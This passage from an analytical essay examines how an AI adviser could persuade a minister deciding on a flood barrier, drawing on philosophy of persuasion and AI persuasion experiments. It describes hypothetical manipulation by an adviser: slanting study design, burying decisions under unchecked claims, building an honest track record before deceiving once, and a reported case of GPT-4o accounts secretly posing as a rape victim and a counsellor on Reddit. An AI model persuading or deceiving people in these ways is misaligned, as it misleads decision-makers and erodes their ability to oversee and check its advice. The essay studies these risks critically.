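John's argument is strongest where explaining isn't feasible. A climate scientist can't talk to every member of the public and correct their philosophy of science. The minister's adviser can explain dredging to her in two sentences, and an adviser far more capable than she is should be especially good at choosing them. The adviser's greater capability makes it easy to leave the fact out unnoticed, but it also removes much of the excuse for doing so. If she hears the explanation and still gives the falling average too much weight, she has at least considered the adviser's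 reasons and rejected them.

### Reasons she didn't ask for

Now suppose the adviser leaves nothing out. On Friday the minister says she will read the hydrology report over the weekend and decide on Monday. An hour later, the adviser sends her a memo with sound arguments that answer every doubt she might have. It sent the memo because it didn't trust her to read the report properly on her own.

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of her ability to recognise or weigh reasons, conveys that distrust to her, and intrudes on something that is hers to deal with. In some decisions, it matters that the choice is one's own as well as right. For the same reason, a philosophy teacher may at first hold back her opinion of an idea so that the students can think about it for themselves.

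Mitchell and Douglas develop the point with the example of Bertha, who has just found out that she is pregnant and isn't sure whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, offers good reasons for one of the options without being asked. A close friend might be entitled to do this, but Alice isn't. She also speaks too early, because Bertha has had no time to think. Mitchell and Douglas suggest that giving the reasons after Bertha has decided can be even more disrespectful, because it implies that she chose badly and may make her doubt her ability to make such decisions at all.

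Critics accept that some of these persuaders behave badly but disagree with Tsai about why. Bondy (2024) argues in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?* that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion, which would leave the ideal intact. Galley (2026) similarly argues in *The Ethics of Persuasion* that Tsai's examples depend on factors outside the giving of reasons. This objection seems partly right about the Friday memo. If a colleague had sent the same memo because the minister's question interested him, there would be little to complain about. But Tsai claimed only that rational persuasion *can* be paternalistic, so he could accept that the fault lies in the adviser's motive, which was distrust.

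Galley also points out that staying silent can insult someone if the reason is distrust of their ability to reason. In his example, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation meets a pregnant waitress who thinks vaccine science is a government fraud. He would happily argue with his audience, but he decides that she can't weigh evidence and says nothing. Galley thinks we have a prima facie obligation not to give up on persuading people for that reason. An adviser that stopped discussing flood risk with the minister because it judged that she couldn't follow the argument would be treating her as a problem to manage.

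If distrust can make both speaking and staying silent objectionable, the adviser can't choose between them by examining its motive. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a 2017 comment on Tsai, may be more helpful. It argues that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. On that account, the adviser could ask the minister whether she wants its view before or after she has read the report.

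The minister's wishes can't settle everything, however. Bertha's pregnancy is her own business, whereas a minister who would rather not hear about a flood risk is putting other people in danger. Mitchell and Douglas note that a soldier's role will often rule out trying to persuade a commanding officer to change course. An official adviser's role is nearly the opposite, since the government appointed it to give reasons about subjects like flooding. If the adviser found an error in the tidal data the day after the minister rejected the barrier, it should still tell her, even though the news may upset her. It has less standing to press its own view on whether lives saved in hospitals this year matter more than lives saved from a flood in twenty years, which she can reasonably want to decide without its help.

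### Choosing what to find out

An adviser can also influence the minister by choosing which evidence will exist. *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, analyses this kind of influence. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In the paper's opening example, a prosecutor who wants a conviction chooses what investigation to run and must report the result truthfully to a judge. The numbers in that example can be applied directly to the flood barrier.

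Suppose nobody has written the hydrology report yet. The minister thinks there is a 30% chance that the city needs the barrier. She will fund it if she comes to think the chance is at least 50%, and otherwise refuse. In this variant, the adviser designs the study and wants the barrier funded whether or not the city needs it.

If it designs a study that always gives the right answer, she will fund the barrier 30% of the time. It can double that with a study that comes out "needed" whenever the city needs the barrier and in 3/7 of the cases where it doesn't. For instance, it might test whether the embankment would hold with every sluice gate upstream jammed shut. Any city in danger would fail this test, but so would many safe ones.

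Imagine a hundred cities like hers, of which 30 need a barrier and 70 don't. The study comes out "needed" for all 30, and for 3/7 of the 70, which is another 30. Half of the 60 cities with that result really need a barrier. The minister knows how the study works, so when she sees "needed" she revises her estimate by Bayes' rule:

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%

That is just enough, and she funds it. If the result is "not needed", she can be certain that it's correct, and she refuses.

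| | She funds the barrier | She decides correctly | Her possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No study | 0% | 70% | Refusing a barrier the city needs (30%) |
| The adviser's study | 60% | 70% | Funding a barrier the city doesn't need (30%) |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 100% | None |

The adviser has raised its chance of success from zero to 60%, and the minister is right exactly as often as she would have been with no study. She now makes one kind of mistake instead of another. Her 50% threshold implies that she considers the two equally bad, but people who live behind the embankment might disagree.

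The minister's estimates after any study, weighted by how often each occurs, must average the 30% she started with. Since she funds the barrier only when her estimate is at least 50%, no study can get it funded more than 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method is to plot the adviser's payoff against the minister's belief, then draw the lowest curve that lies on or above the plot and never bends upwards. The curve's height at the minister's starting belief is the adviser's best achievable average payoff. Here, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0% to 1 at a belief of 50%, then stays flat, so its height at 30% is 0.6.

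The minister would do better if she could bind herself to refuse unless the chance reached 75%. The adviser's best study would then give false alarms in only 1/7 of the safe cases, so she would fund the barrier 40% of the time and make the right decision 90% of the time. She would find this rule hard to keep, because if a study put the chance at 60%, she would be tempted to fund it anyway.

These results depend on several assumptions, and each could fail in a real ministry:

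- *The adviser and the minister start with the same estimate.* People often don't, and they may also disagree about what a piece of evidence means. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, in *Change My View*, describe models in which shared evidence rationally drives people further apart because their background assumptions differ.
- *The adviser fixes the design before it knows the answer, and can't change or hide the result.* Suppose instead that it can run ten independent studies, each with a one-in-five chance of a false alarm, and show her only one. If the city is safe, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. It could then hand her a study that is accurate in every line.
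- *The minister understands the design and applies Bayes' rule correctly.* If she took any result of "needed" at face value, the adviser could use a study that always came out that way, and she would fund the barrier every time.
- *She has no other source of evidence.* A minister who could order a second study wouldn't have to settle for the first.
- *The adviser cares only about getting the barrier funded.*

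The last assumption doesn't fit the adviser in the original case, which sincerely believes that the city needs the barrier. Suppose the adviser is 95% sure, while the minister still starts at 30%. The adviser then expects a perfectly accurate study to come out "needed" 95% of the time. It expects the slanted study to give that result in those cases and in 3/7 of the remaining 5%, or about 97% of the time overall. Slanting the study adds only two percentage points, so an adviser that is confident for good reasons loses little if the study is accurate instead.

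It's hard to say what the adviser does wrong in using the slanted study. The adviser tells no lies and hides nothing, and the minister ends up with exactly the belief that the evidence supports, so her state of mind isn't faulty on the trickery account. Breakey's definition doesn't apply either, because nobody knows what the better study would have found, and so the adviser isn't suppressing a known fact. On Klenk's account it is manipulation, because the aim of revealing reasons to her doesn't explain the study's design.

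Perhaps the clearest complaint is that the adviser failed in its role. A judge knows that a prosecutor works for one side, but the minister's adviser is supposed to serve her judgment. It therefore owed her an accurate study if one would have cost no more. Telling her how the slanted study worked doesn't put this right, especially if she lacks the training to see how the jammed sluice gates affect the result.

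### Contrary evidence when there isn't room for everything

Even a scrupulous adviser can't tell the minister everything it knows about the river. Breakey allows a persuader to put the strongest points first and frame the argument around them. If time is short, the persuader may also leave out contrary evidence, provided the aim is to make room for what matters most and not to hide the evidence. Lack of time doesn't justify such omissions in long or repeated conversations. Mentioning a fact only in the small print, so that nobody will notice it, counts as suppressing it.

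An AI adviser that talks to the minister every day can't keep blaming a lack of time for what it leaves out. Her attention is limited, so the adviser has to decide what deserves it. If she asks for two pages, she has agreed to a short brief but not to a one-sided one. That would be different if she had asked for the best case for the barrier, because then she would know what she was getting.

Giving both sides equal space can also mislead. Mitchell and Douglas describe an experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues on beliefs about the scientific consensus on climate change. When participants learned that 97% of climate experts accept human-caused climate change, but also saw a petition against the idea signed by 31,000 supposed scientists, the two cancelled out, and on average their estimates of the consensus didn't change significantly. An adviser that set one weak objection beside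 each strong argument could leave the minister similarly misinformed, so it should give her the evidence and also tell her honestly how strong each piece is.

A workable rule might be to include whatever could change her decision, judged by what *she* would find relevant. If she now puts the chance that the city needs the barrier at 60%, a dispute about one tide gauge that might lower that to 58% can go in an appendix, but a rival survey that might lower it to 45% belongs on the first page. The adviser would also have to consider its omissions together, because leaving out five minor facts that would each have lowered her estimate by three points is enough to reverse her decision.

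The falling river level passes this test because it might change the minister's mind, even though the adviser thinks it shouldn't. So the adviser should report it and explain the dredging. The adviser may also learn something from her response. Perhaps she represented the city for twenty years before she joined the government and remembers that the last two floods came down the river after heavy rain, with no storm at sea. If the adviser never mentions the river level, she may have no reason to bring this up.

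## When the adviser far outmatches the person advised

An adviser that reports every fact that might change the minister's decision could give her a great many, and an AI system can produce them much faster than she can look into them. Recent experiments suggest that this speed accounts for much of AI systems' persuasiveness. They also give some idea of how wide the capability gap already is, at least for one skill in one setting.

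### AI systems against debaters and canvassers

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants exchanged typed messages with a persuader about one of ten positions on UK policy. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

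The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, competed against expert persuaders: winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The experts could prepare in advance and win bonuses of £1,000.

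In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people about 14 points on average, about six points more than the debaters did. In the third experiment, the AI systems moved people about six points more than the canvassers did.

Some of the debaters were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said at key moments, but they still fell 4.1 points short of it. The researchers also tried limiting the AI to roughly human speed and message length. Without these limits, it replied in under a second with messages of nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limited AI fell 4.2 points short of the unrestricted version, about level with the coached debaters.

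Slowing the AI down also cut the number of fact-checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After accounting for this number, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between people and AI systems. Participants who talked to the slowed AI thought its arguments were weaker and that they had learned less from it, but their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood dropped only about half as much.

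In the fourth experiment, participants talked to either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6 and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for this charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p.

An earlier study suggested that facts matter more than psychological technique. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk to 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues, with the model following one of several persuasion strategies. Telling a model to provide plenty of facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Some other strategies, such as recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral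 values, were less persuasive than that basic instruction to persuade. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a persuasive gain of about 0.3 points.

But the facts were often wrong. An automated checker, which the researchers had compared with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims accurate overall, though the share tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also generated a dozen or more possible replies at a time and used a reward model to pick the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made the smaller, openly available models more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

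The models probably made false claims because they made so many claims overall, and the false ones may not have helped them persuade. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but wasn't detectably more persuasive. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made it more accurate but not more persuasive. These 2025 results give developers some reason to build advisers that check their claims first, since such advisers might lose little influence.

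### Whether the effects survive outside the laboratory

These people were paid online volunteers, not officials, and they talked to strangers about policies they had no power to decide. A minister who has studied flood defences for years and must answer for her decision in parliament may be much harder to influence.

Other researchers doubt that the results carry over to the wider world at all. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that AI systems can change minds in experiments but argues that getting people's attention, which experimenters pay for, is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that an AI system costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful but wouldn't transform an election.

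In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a piece for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) guesses that AI persuasion, broadly defined, is between the ordinary human level and the ordinary professional level. Linch gives more weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to have had in the world than to experiments in contrived settings. Linch also notes that the donations studied were fractions of a pound, and people may decide differently about sums large enough to matter to them.

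Linch also describes a contrasting case, in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran accounts written by GPT-4o on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts outperformed about 98% of the forum's users. In OpenAI's own test, in which contractors rated arguments of the same kind, the model had beaten only about 78% of human writers. The two measures aren't really comparable, and the accounts lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Still, the case shows that persuasion doesn't have to be stronger in the laboratory than outside it.

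When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. In the June version of their paper, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), the researchers concluded that AI was a better conversational persuader than the most expert people they could recruit. In the November version, they limited this claim to text conversations.

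Some of these doubts matter less for the minister's adviser. It has no trouble getting her attention, because she consults it every day. Fading also matters less, because her new opinion only has to last until she signs the contract. But her support would have to rise a long way. If she starts at 30 out of 100 and moves by the average 14 points, she is still against the barrier. The 2025 study estimated that a model with every persuasive advantage would move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, which would take her just past the middle. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

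Existing relationships between ministers and experts may be a better guide. A comment on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares AI systems to technical advisers, who often exaggerate threats from their own field or have political biases. The commenter thinks such advisers have quite a bit of influence on decision-makers without being extremely persuasive, and expects AI systems to be similar unless they become superintelligent at persuasion or decision-making. This seems a fair picture of the present. The remaining problem is an adviser with a much larger advantage. Current experiments don't demonstrate such an advantage, but they make it easier to imagine.

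### More claims than anyone can check

Rational persuasion leaves people able to weigh the reasons and reject them, but it's not obvious that anyone can weigh 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasts 14 minutes.

Suppose the minister's adviser makes that many claims about the barrier in a quarter of an hour, all of them relevant and openly stated. At five minutes per claim, her staff would need about three hours to check them. If the adviser were as accurate as the average model in the 2025 experiments, about seven of the claims would be wrong, and she probably couldn't tell which. In the 2026 experiments, whether participants felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

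A person can weigh a reason without checking it. When a civil engineer tells a minister that an embankment is four metres high, he gives her a reason even though she doesn't measure it herself. But the strength of that reason depends on the assumption that he knows what he's talking about and is telling the truth. Thirty more figures that she can't check would depend on the same assumption, so if she doubts it, the longer list shouldn't make her less doubtful.

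Hackenburg and colleagues mention several possible reasons why the number of claims matters, but their data can't separate them. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the argument a particular listener finds most convincing. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

The first explanation is compatible with rational persuasion, since more evidence should normally convince people more. The second is too, if the argument that persuades the minister is a good one. If she cares about schools and the adviser's twenty-third claim is that the flood plain contains nine of them, she has learned something relevant to her decision. But a longer list is also more likely to include a bad argument that sways her, such as an appeal to the forty million already spent on surveys.

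The third explanation is more troubling. When people compiled the arguments, their number was a reasonable sign of a case's strength. Someone who could recite 37 facts in favour of a barrier had probably studied the subject, and few people would do that much work for a hopeless case. An AI system can produce 37 claims for either side in a few seconds, so the number is almost no evidence of which side is stronger. A minister who still relies on it is making a mistake. On Noggle's account, an adviser that knows this and lengthens its list would be manipulating her, even if every claim were true.

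Spot checks would help her somewhat. If seven of the 37 claims are false and her staff check ten at random, they have about a 91% chance of catching at least one, which would show that the adviser is careless. But if only one claim is false and the whole case depends on it, ten random checks will miss it 73% of the time. It would be better to check the few claims that would change the decision if they were wrong. For the barrier, these might be the height of a storm surge, the height of the embankment and the cost. An independent engineer should probably draw up this list, because the adviser could leave its weakest claim off it.

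If the minister would still support the barrier based only on the few claims that she or her staff checked, the adviser has persuaded her rationally and the unchecked claims did no harm. If she would not, either the sheer number of claims moved her or she took the adviser's word for them. Taking its word may be perfectly sensible, but she and her colleagues ought to know that she has done so.

Slowing the adviser to human speed would make its advice easier to check, but it wouldn't rule out manipulation. A person can check twelve claims more easily than 37, but the adviser would still choose which twelve to present and could leave out evidence against its recommendation.

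### When being convinced stops being evidence

Checking may also fail at a deeper level. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, an article in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that highly persuasive AI would weaken people's justification for believing whatever arguments convince them of. It starts from two claims about technology and draws a conclusion about knowledge. With the intermediate steps filled in, the argument looks roughly like this:

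1. Within our lifetimes, AI systems will become far more persuasive than people.
2. Because of technical difficulties in training them, it's plausible that these systems won't be reliably truthful.
3. Such a system could therefore convince people of false conclusions almost as easily as true ones.
4. Being convinced by an argument is evidence for its conclusion only if true conclusions are more likely to convince people than false ones.
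5. So if people know that an argument may come from such a system, the fact that it convinces them gives them little or no reason to believe it.

Philosophers call this *undercutting defeat*. In the standard example, you see a wall that looks red and believe that it is red. Then you learn that a red lamp is shining on it. The wall may well be red, but its appearance is no longer evidence of that, because a white wall would look the same.

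Some invented numbers show how this could happen to the minister. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the city needs the barrier. Her adviser is so skilled that when it argues for something true it convinces her 95% of the time, and when it argues for something false it convinces her 90% of the time. It argues for the barrier, and she finds the argument overwhelming. If she knew these rates, she could use Bayes' rule to work out how much that should count:

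(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.475 / 0.925 ≈ 51%

She may feel certain, but she is justified in raising her confidence only from 50% to about 51%. A civil servant who convinces her of truths only half the time and of falsehoods 20% of the time is much less persuasive, but his success is much better evidence. If he convinces her, her confidence should rise from 50% to 0.25 / 0.35, or about 71%.

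She would learn more from the AI adviser's rare failures to persuade her than from its successes. If it argued for the barrier and didn't convince her, the chance that the city needs the barrier would fall to 0.025 / 0.075, or about 33%, because the adviser is twice as likely to fail when its conclusion is false. But it fails less than 8% of the time, so she would seldom learn much from talking to it.

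How worried she should be depends on how well each premise is supported. The first is still a forecast, because a six-point advantage in a text conversation isn't far beyond human ability, and Linch's estimate is lower still. The 2025 experiments give some support to the second, because the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate, but they also suggest that developers could avoid much of the loss of accuracy. The closest evidence for the third is that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasive impact in 2026. But that evidence is about individual claims, and nobody has measured anything like the 95% and 90% in the example.

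Another objection is that the minister can examine the argument itself instead of relying on a feeling of conviction. If the adviser shows her that the record surge was 5.1 metres and the embankment is four metres high, she can see that the water would have come over the top, regardless of the adviser's persuasiveness or its aims. This seems right for short arguments whose premises somebody can check independently. It's much less reassuring for a flood model with two hundred assumptions. She might go through it page by page and find nothing wrong, but if the adviser is good enough at hiding errors from people like her, she would find nothing wrong even if the model were flawed. Her belief that she had checked the model would then be no better evidence that it was sound than her feeling of conviction.

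A good barrister can make a guilty client sound innocent, but juries can still cope because they know the barrister is an advocate, hear another advocate of similar ability and see witnesses questioned. A minister alone with her adviser has none of these safeguards unless somebody arranges them, so people's long experience with skilled advocates doesn't show that she can cope with an adviser who far outmatches her.

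*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* says that the loss would be pervasive. One reason might be that people often can't tell where an argument came from. If the minister knows that her civil servants draft their memos with AI systems, a convincing memo from a colleague of twenty years may deserve some of the same suspicion. She would then give less weight to people whose arguments used to deserve a lot of it.

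The article also warns about motivated reasoning, in which people look for support for what they already want to believe. The minister would rather build hospitals. If she asks a super-persuasive system for the best case against the barrier, she will get one she finds completely convincing, and she may honestly think she has examined the question. The adviser causes this without trying to manipulate her, by answering a fair request too well.

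She could ignore all the adviser's arguments, but then she would be left with whatever she already believed. If the city does need the barrier, it would flood because she had sensibly learned to distrust the one adviser that was right. An adviser with a true and important warning to give therefore has its own reasons not to be equally convincing about everything.

### Trusting the adviser instead of its arguments

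The calculation for the minister assumed that the adviser was equally likely to argue for the barrier whether or not the city needed one. That would be true of an adviser built to promote construction projects. But suppose the minister knows that her adviser argues only for what it believes, and that its beliefs about questions like this are right 90% of the time.

Now she learns something before she has read a word of the argument. If the adviser is equally reliable whether the answer is yes or no, the bare fact that it supports the barrier should take her from 50% to 90%. Reading the argument and being convinced by it then takes her from 90% to about 90.5%:

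(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.90) = 0.855 / 0.945 ≈ 90.5%

An honest adviser can still give a decision-maker excellent evidence, no matter how skilled the adviser is at persuasion. But nearly all of that evidence comes from the adviser's reliability rather than the reasons it gives. The decision-maker is like a patient who listens to a specialist explain a scan, then agrees to the operation because the specialist is usually right.

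Persuading a decision-maker by citing the adviser's record seems to be rational persuasion, because the record is a reason she can weigh and reject. But it seems wrong for the adviser to let her think that she has independently understood the case for the barrier. She will then be too confident in her own judgment and may not notice that she is depending on the adviser's. It would be more honest for the adviser to say, "You can't check this model in the time you have. My forecasts of this kind have been right nine times out of ten."

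That helps her only if the record exists and someone other than the adviser keeps it. Some records are easy to build. For example, the adviser could forecast the height of every high tide for a year, and her staff could compare the forecasts with the gauges. Serious floods are too rare for this, so she would have to assume that skill with tides carries over to storm surges, and it may do so only partly. Even a perfect record on both would be little evidence that the adviser's estimate of the barrier's cost is right.

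A track record also shows how often the adviser has been right, but it doesn't prove that the adviser is sincere now. A system that had some other reason to promote the barrier could forecast tides honestly for years and then mislead the minister once, like the patient liar in Gorin's example. Each accurate forecast would make the eventual deception more effective. To rule this out, she would need evidence about how the system works or how its developers trained it, and few ministers could assess that evidence without relying on another expert.

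The adviser's reasons are useful even when her confidence comes mostly from trust and the reasons add only half a percentage point to it. They let her correct the adviser, as she might with her memory of the last two floods. Her civil servants can check parts of the argument that she can't. She also has to defend the decision to people who have no reason to trust the adviser, such as a family who will lose their home to the building site, and telling them that the adviser is usually right isn't much of an answer.

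Trust in a single system creates a further problem if everyone relies on the same one. *Sophistry on steroids?*, an article on the ethics and politics of persuasive AI, argues that the main danger is a few powerful actors coming to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people use to discuss political and moral questions. Hackenburg and colleagues are also concerned that companies supplying persuasive systems could influence public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If one company supplies advisers to the whole cabinet, the minister may consult five colleagues about the barrier, hear the same argument from all of them, and mistake it for five independent opinions.

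### Techniques that work better for true conclusions

The adviser could also try to persuade in ways that work better when it is right. The blogger Scott Alexander's 2017 essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* distinguishes *symmetric* weapons, which work equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong, from *asymmetric* ones, which work better for people who are right. He counts violence and rhetoric as symmetric. Logical debate is asymmetric, at least in ideal conditions, because the side that is right has better evidence to offer. Alexander argues that people who rely on symmetric weapons can win only by being stronger, whether or not they are right.

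An asymmetric weapon in this sense is a *truth-sensitive technique*, a way of persuading that works better for true conclusions than for false ones. A simple measure of this is the chance that the technique convinces someone of a truth divided by the chance that it convinces her of a falsehood. In the invented figures, this ratio was 95 / 90, or about 1.06, for the super-persuasive adviser and 50 / 20, or 2.5, for the civil servant. If the ratio is exactly 1, the fact that the listener was convinced is no evidence of whether the conclusion is true.

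A confident tone probably scores close to 1, because anyone can adopt it. A forecast that could fail scores much higher, because it would probably fail if the adviser's conclusion were false. Suppose the adviser says in October that if its surge model is right, water will reach the third step of the old harbour wall at least twice before Christmas, which hardly ever happens. If the model is wrong, the steps will probably stay dry and the adviser will look foolish.

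The experiments suggest that packing a conversation with facts is not a very truth-sensitive way to persuade, even though there should be more facts on the side of the truth. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Whether a technique is truth-sensitive also depends on who is listening. A mathematical proof is highly truth-sensitive for a mathematician, who would find the gap in a false one, but someone who can't follow the symbols will be equally impressed by a proof and a fake. The adviser's flood model might likewise be very good evidence for a hydrologist and nearly worthless for the minister. As the capability gap grows, she can check fewer of the adviser's arguments. To remain truth-sensitive, the adviser has to keep looking for arguments simple enough for her to notice when they are wrong.

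Choosing an argument that her staff can check can make the adviser less likely to convince her of the truth. Suppose the adviser has two arguments to choose from. The brilliant one convinces her of truths 95% of the time and falsehoods 90% of the time. The other is short, and her staff can check all of it. It convinces her of truths 60% of the time and falsehoods 6% of the time. If the short argument convinces her, her confidence should rise from 50% to about 91%, so it leaves her far better informed. But if the city does need the barrier, the short argument fails to convince her 40% of the time, compared with 5% for the brilliant one.

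An adviser that cared only about the barrier would choose the first argument, and so would one that wanted a useless barrier. That is a good reason for the minister to insist on the second. She can't see which kind of adviser she has, but she can see which kind of argument it uses. If she makes it clear that she will act only on arguments her staff can check, an honest adviser at least has some incentive to find better ones, and a dishonest adviser loses most of its advantage. She will sometimes reject a true conclusion as a result, and if that conclusion concerns a flood, people may die. (Whether the stakes could ever justify using the first argument anyway is a question about good ends.)

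The adviser can reduce this drawback by using its ability differently. A system far more capable than the minister should be good at finding the one measurement that would settle the matter, or at reducing a two-hundred-page model to the two assumptions that determine the result. When Hackenburg and colleagues rewarded a model for changing minds, it became slightly less accurate. A developer could instead reward a model for how well people can tell its true conclusions from its false ones after hearing its arguments. How well this would work is an open question, but it would at least be a better training goal than changing minds.

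### Value questions that no measurement can settle

Forecasts and measurements help only with things that can be measured. Even if the minister accepts every figure about the river, she still has to weigh lives saved in hospitals now against deaths in a flood that may not come for thirty years. The adviser believes a death in thirty years is as bad as a death now, and it can argue for this better than any philosopher.

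Nobody can check an AI adviser's answer to a moral question such as how much future lives matter. There may be a true answer, but no measurement will ever reveal it, so the adviser can't build a track record on such questions. A minister it advises therefore can't work out how often it persuades her of moral truths and how often of moral falsehoods. If she suspects that it could have persuaded her of the opposite view just as easily, her being persuaded is mainly evidence of which side it chose to argue.

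The positions in the experiments were partly of this kind, because facts bear on what a government should do but rarely settle it. Fact-checkers could judge whether a model's claims were accurate, but not whether the model had moved people towards the right policy.

The minister can check parts of some moral arguments. The adviser might point out that last year she approved rail safety measures costing four million for each life they were expected to save, and that the barrier would cost two million per life. She can look up both figures, and the comparison gives her a real reason to reconsider, but it doesn't settle which decision she should revise. She could fund the barrier or decide that she spent too much on rail safety. If the adviser mentions only the first option, it has answered the moral question for her.

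People may not be especially easy to lead on moral questions. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes and colleagues, 2026) reports that people defer to AI systems on these questions, but within limits. A minister has particular reason to limit her deference, because voters gave her government, not the adviser, the authority to decide how to balance one group's interests against another's.

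A rule that the adviser say nothing about values seems too strict, because the minister may have overlooked something. If she has never considered the people who will be born behind the embankment over the next thirty years, a good human colleague would mention them, and silence would be a strange way to respect her judgment. But raising a consideration is different from pressing it with all the adviser's skill. The adviser could state the point once, as plainly as a colleague would, and add the best reply it knows, for instance that hospital patients are certain to exist, while the flood may never happen. She might still get the answer wrong, but so might the adviser, and on this question neither can show the other who is wrong.

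## Demonstrations and emotional appeals

A plainly stated point may not move the minister, however relevant it is. Instead of arguing further, the adviser could demonstrate a flood in a tank, point to its past forecasts, or play her a film of the city's streets under water.

### Showing her the flood

Dow (2019), in *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, distinguishes telling someone that a premise is true from letting her see that it is. In the Hebrew Bible, the prophet Jonah warns the people of Nineveh that destruction is coming, and they have to take his word for it. Dow imagines a variant in which Jonah shows them armies massing on the nearby hills. The people could then see the danger for themselves, and Jonah's honesty would matter much less.

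A scale model could do something similar for the minister. Suppose engineers build the harbour and its four-metre embankment in a tank at one-hundredth scale. She turns a wheel to raise the water, and just above four centimetres it runs over the wall into the model streets. She can also try lower levels and see the results for herself. But the tank shows only what a surge of more than four metres would do, not how often the sea rises that high. It could also mislead her about things she wouldn't think to ask. Events at this scale should run ten times faster than at sea, so if the engineers keep the water high for an hour, she is watching a ten-hour surge.

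Now suppose the adviser plays her a computer-generated film in which brown water comes over the embankment, fills the high street and covers the parked cars. The film depends on assumptions she can't see about how high the surge was, whether it arrived at high tide, whether the embankment broke and whether the pumps were working, even though watching it may feel like seeing the flood. The same software could make thirty centimetres of water or three metres look equally real, so the film's realism is not a truth-sensitive technique.

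The adviser could make the film more like the tank by listing the film's assumptions and letting her staff change them. They would soon find out whether the water covers the cars only when every pump fails. They could also simulate the last flood and compare the result with the marks the water left on buildings. This would test the simulation only if nobody had already adjusted it to match those marks.

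### When a good record is evidence

The minister can also compare the adviser's past forecasts with what happened. How much the comparison tells her depends on the subject.

A forecaster's record is impressive only if it beats the obvious guess, because easy predictions are nearly always right. If a city floods once a century, someone who says "no flood tomorrow" every day will be wrong about once in 36,500 days.

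A demonstration also has to be long enough. Suppose the adviser forecasts 300 high tides in a row to within ten centimetres. If its errors were independent, an adviser that missed one tide in a hundred would have only a 5% chance of doing this. But an adviser that missed one in four would have a 6% chance of getting ten in a row right, so ten successes are much weaker evidence that an adviser is reliable.

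For rare events, even a long wait may not help. Suppose one adviser puts the yearly flood risk at one in a hundred and a rival puts it at one in a thousand, and the minister thinks each is equally likely to be right. Ten years then pass without a flood. The chance of that was about 90% on one estimate and 99% on the other, so her confidence in the higher estimate should fall only slightly:

0.904 / (0.904 + 0.990) ≈ 48%

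After a century without a flood, it would still be 29%. She could learn faster by looking at many places at once. If the advisers made the same two estimates for 200 similar cities, one adviser would expect about ten floods in five years and the other about one. The cities should be on different coasts, since a single storm can flood several neighbours.

Some forecasts never get a fair test because people act on them. If the adviser warns that a sluice gate will fail and the minister replaces it, nobody learns whether the old gate would have failed. Cost forecasts for large projects do get tested, but such projects are few and take years to finish. By then, the ministry may have replaced the adviser with a newer system that has no track record.

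### Whether feelings can be right

The film will probably frighten the minister as well as inform her. On a strict view, the fear alone makes the film suspect, because an adviser can make someone more afraid without giving her more evidence, for instance by adding ominous music. Sawicki (2014) describes US Supreme Court cases suggesting that images are uniquely dangerous because they are less rational and more emotionally powerful than text.

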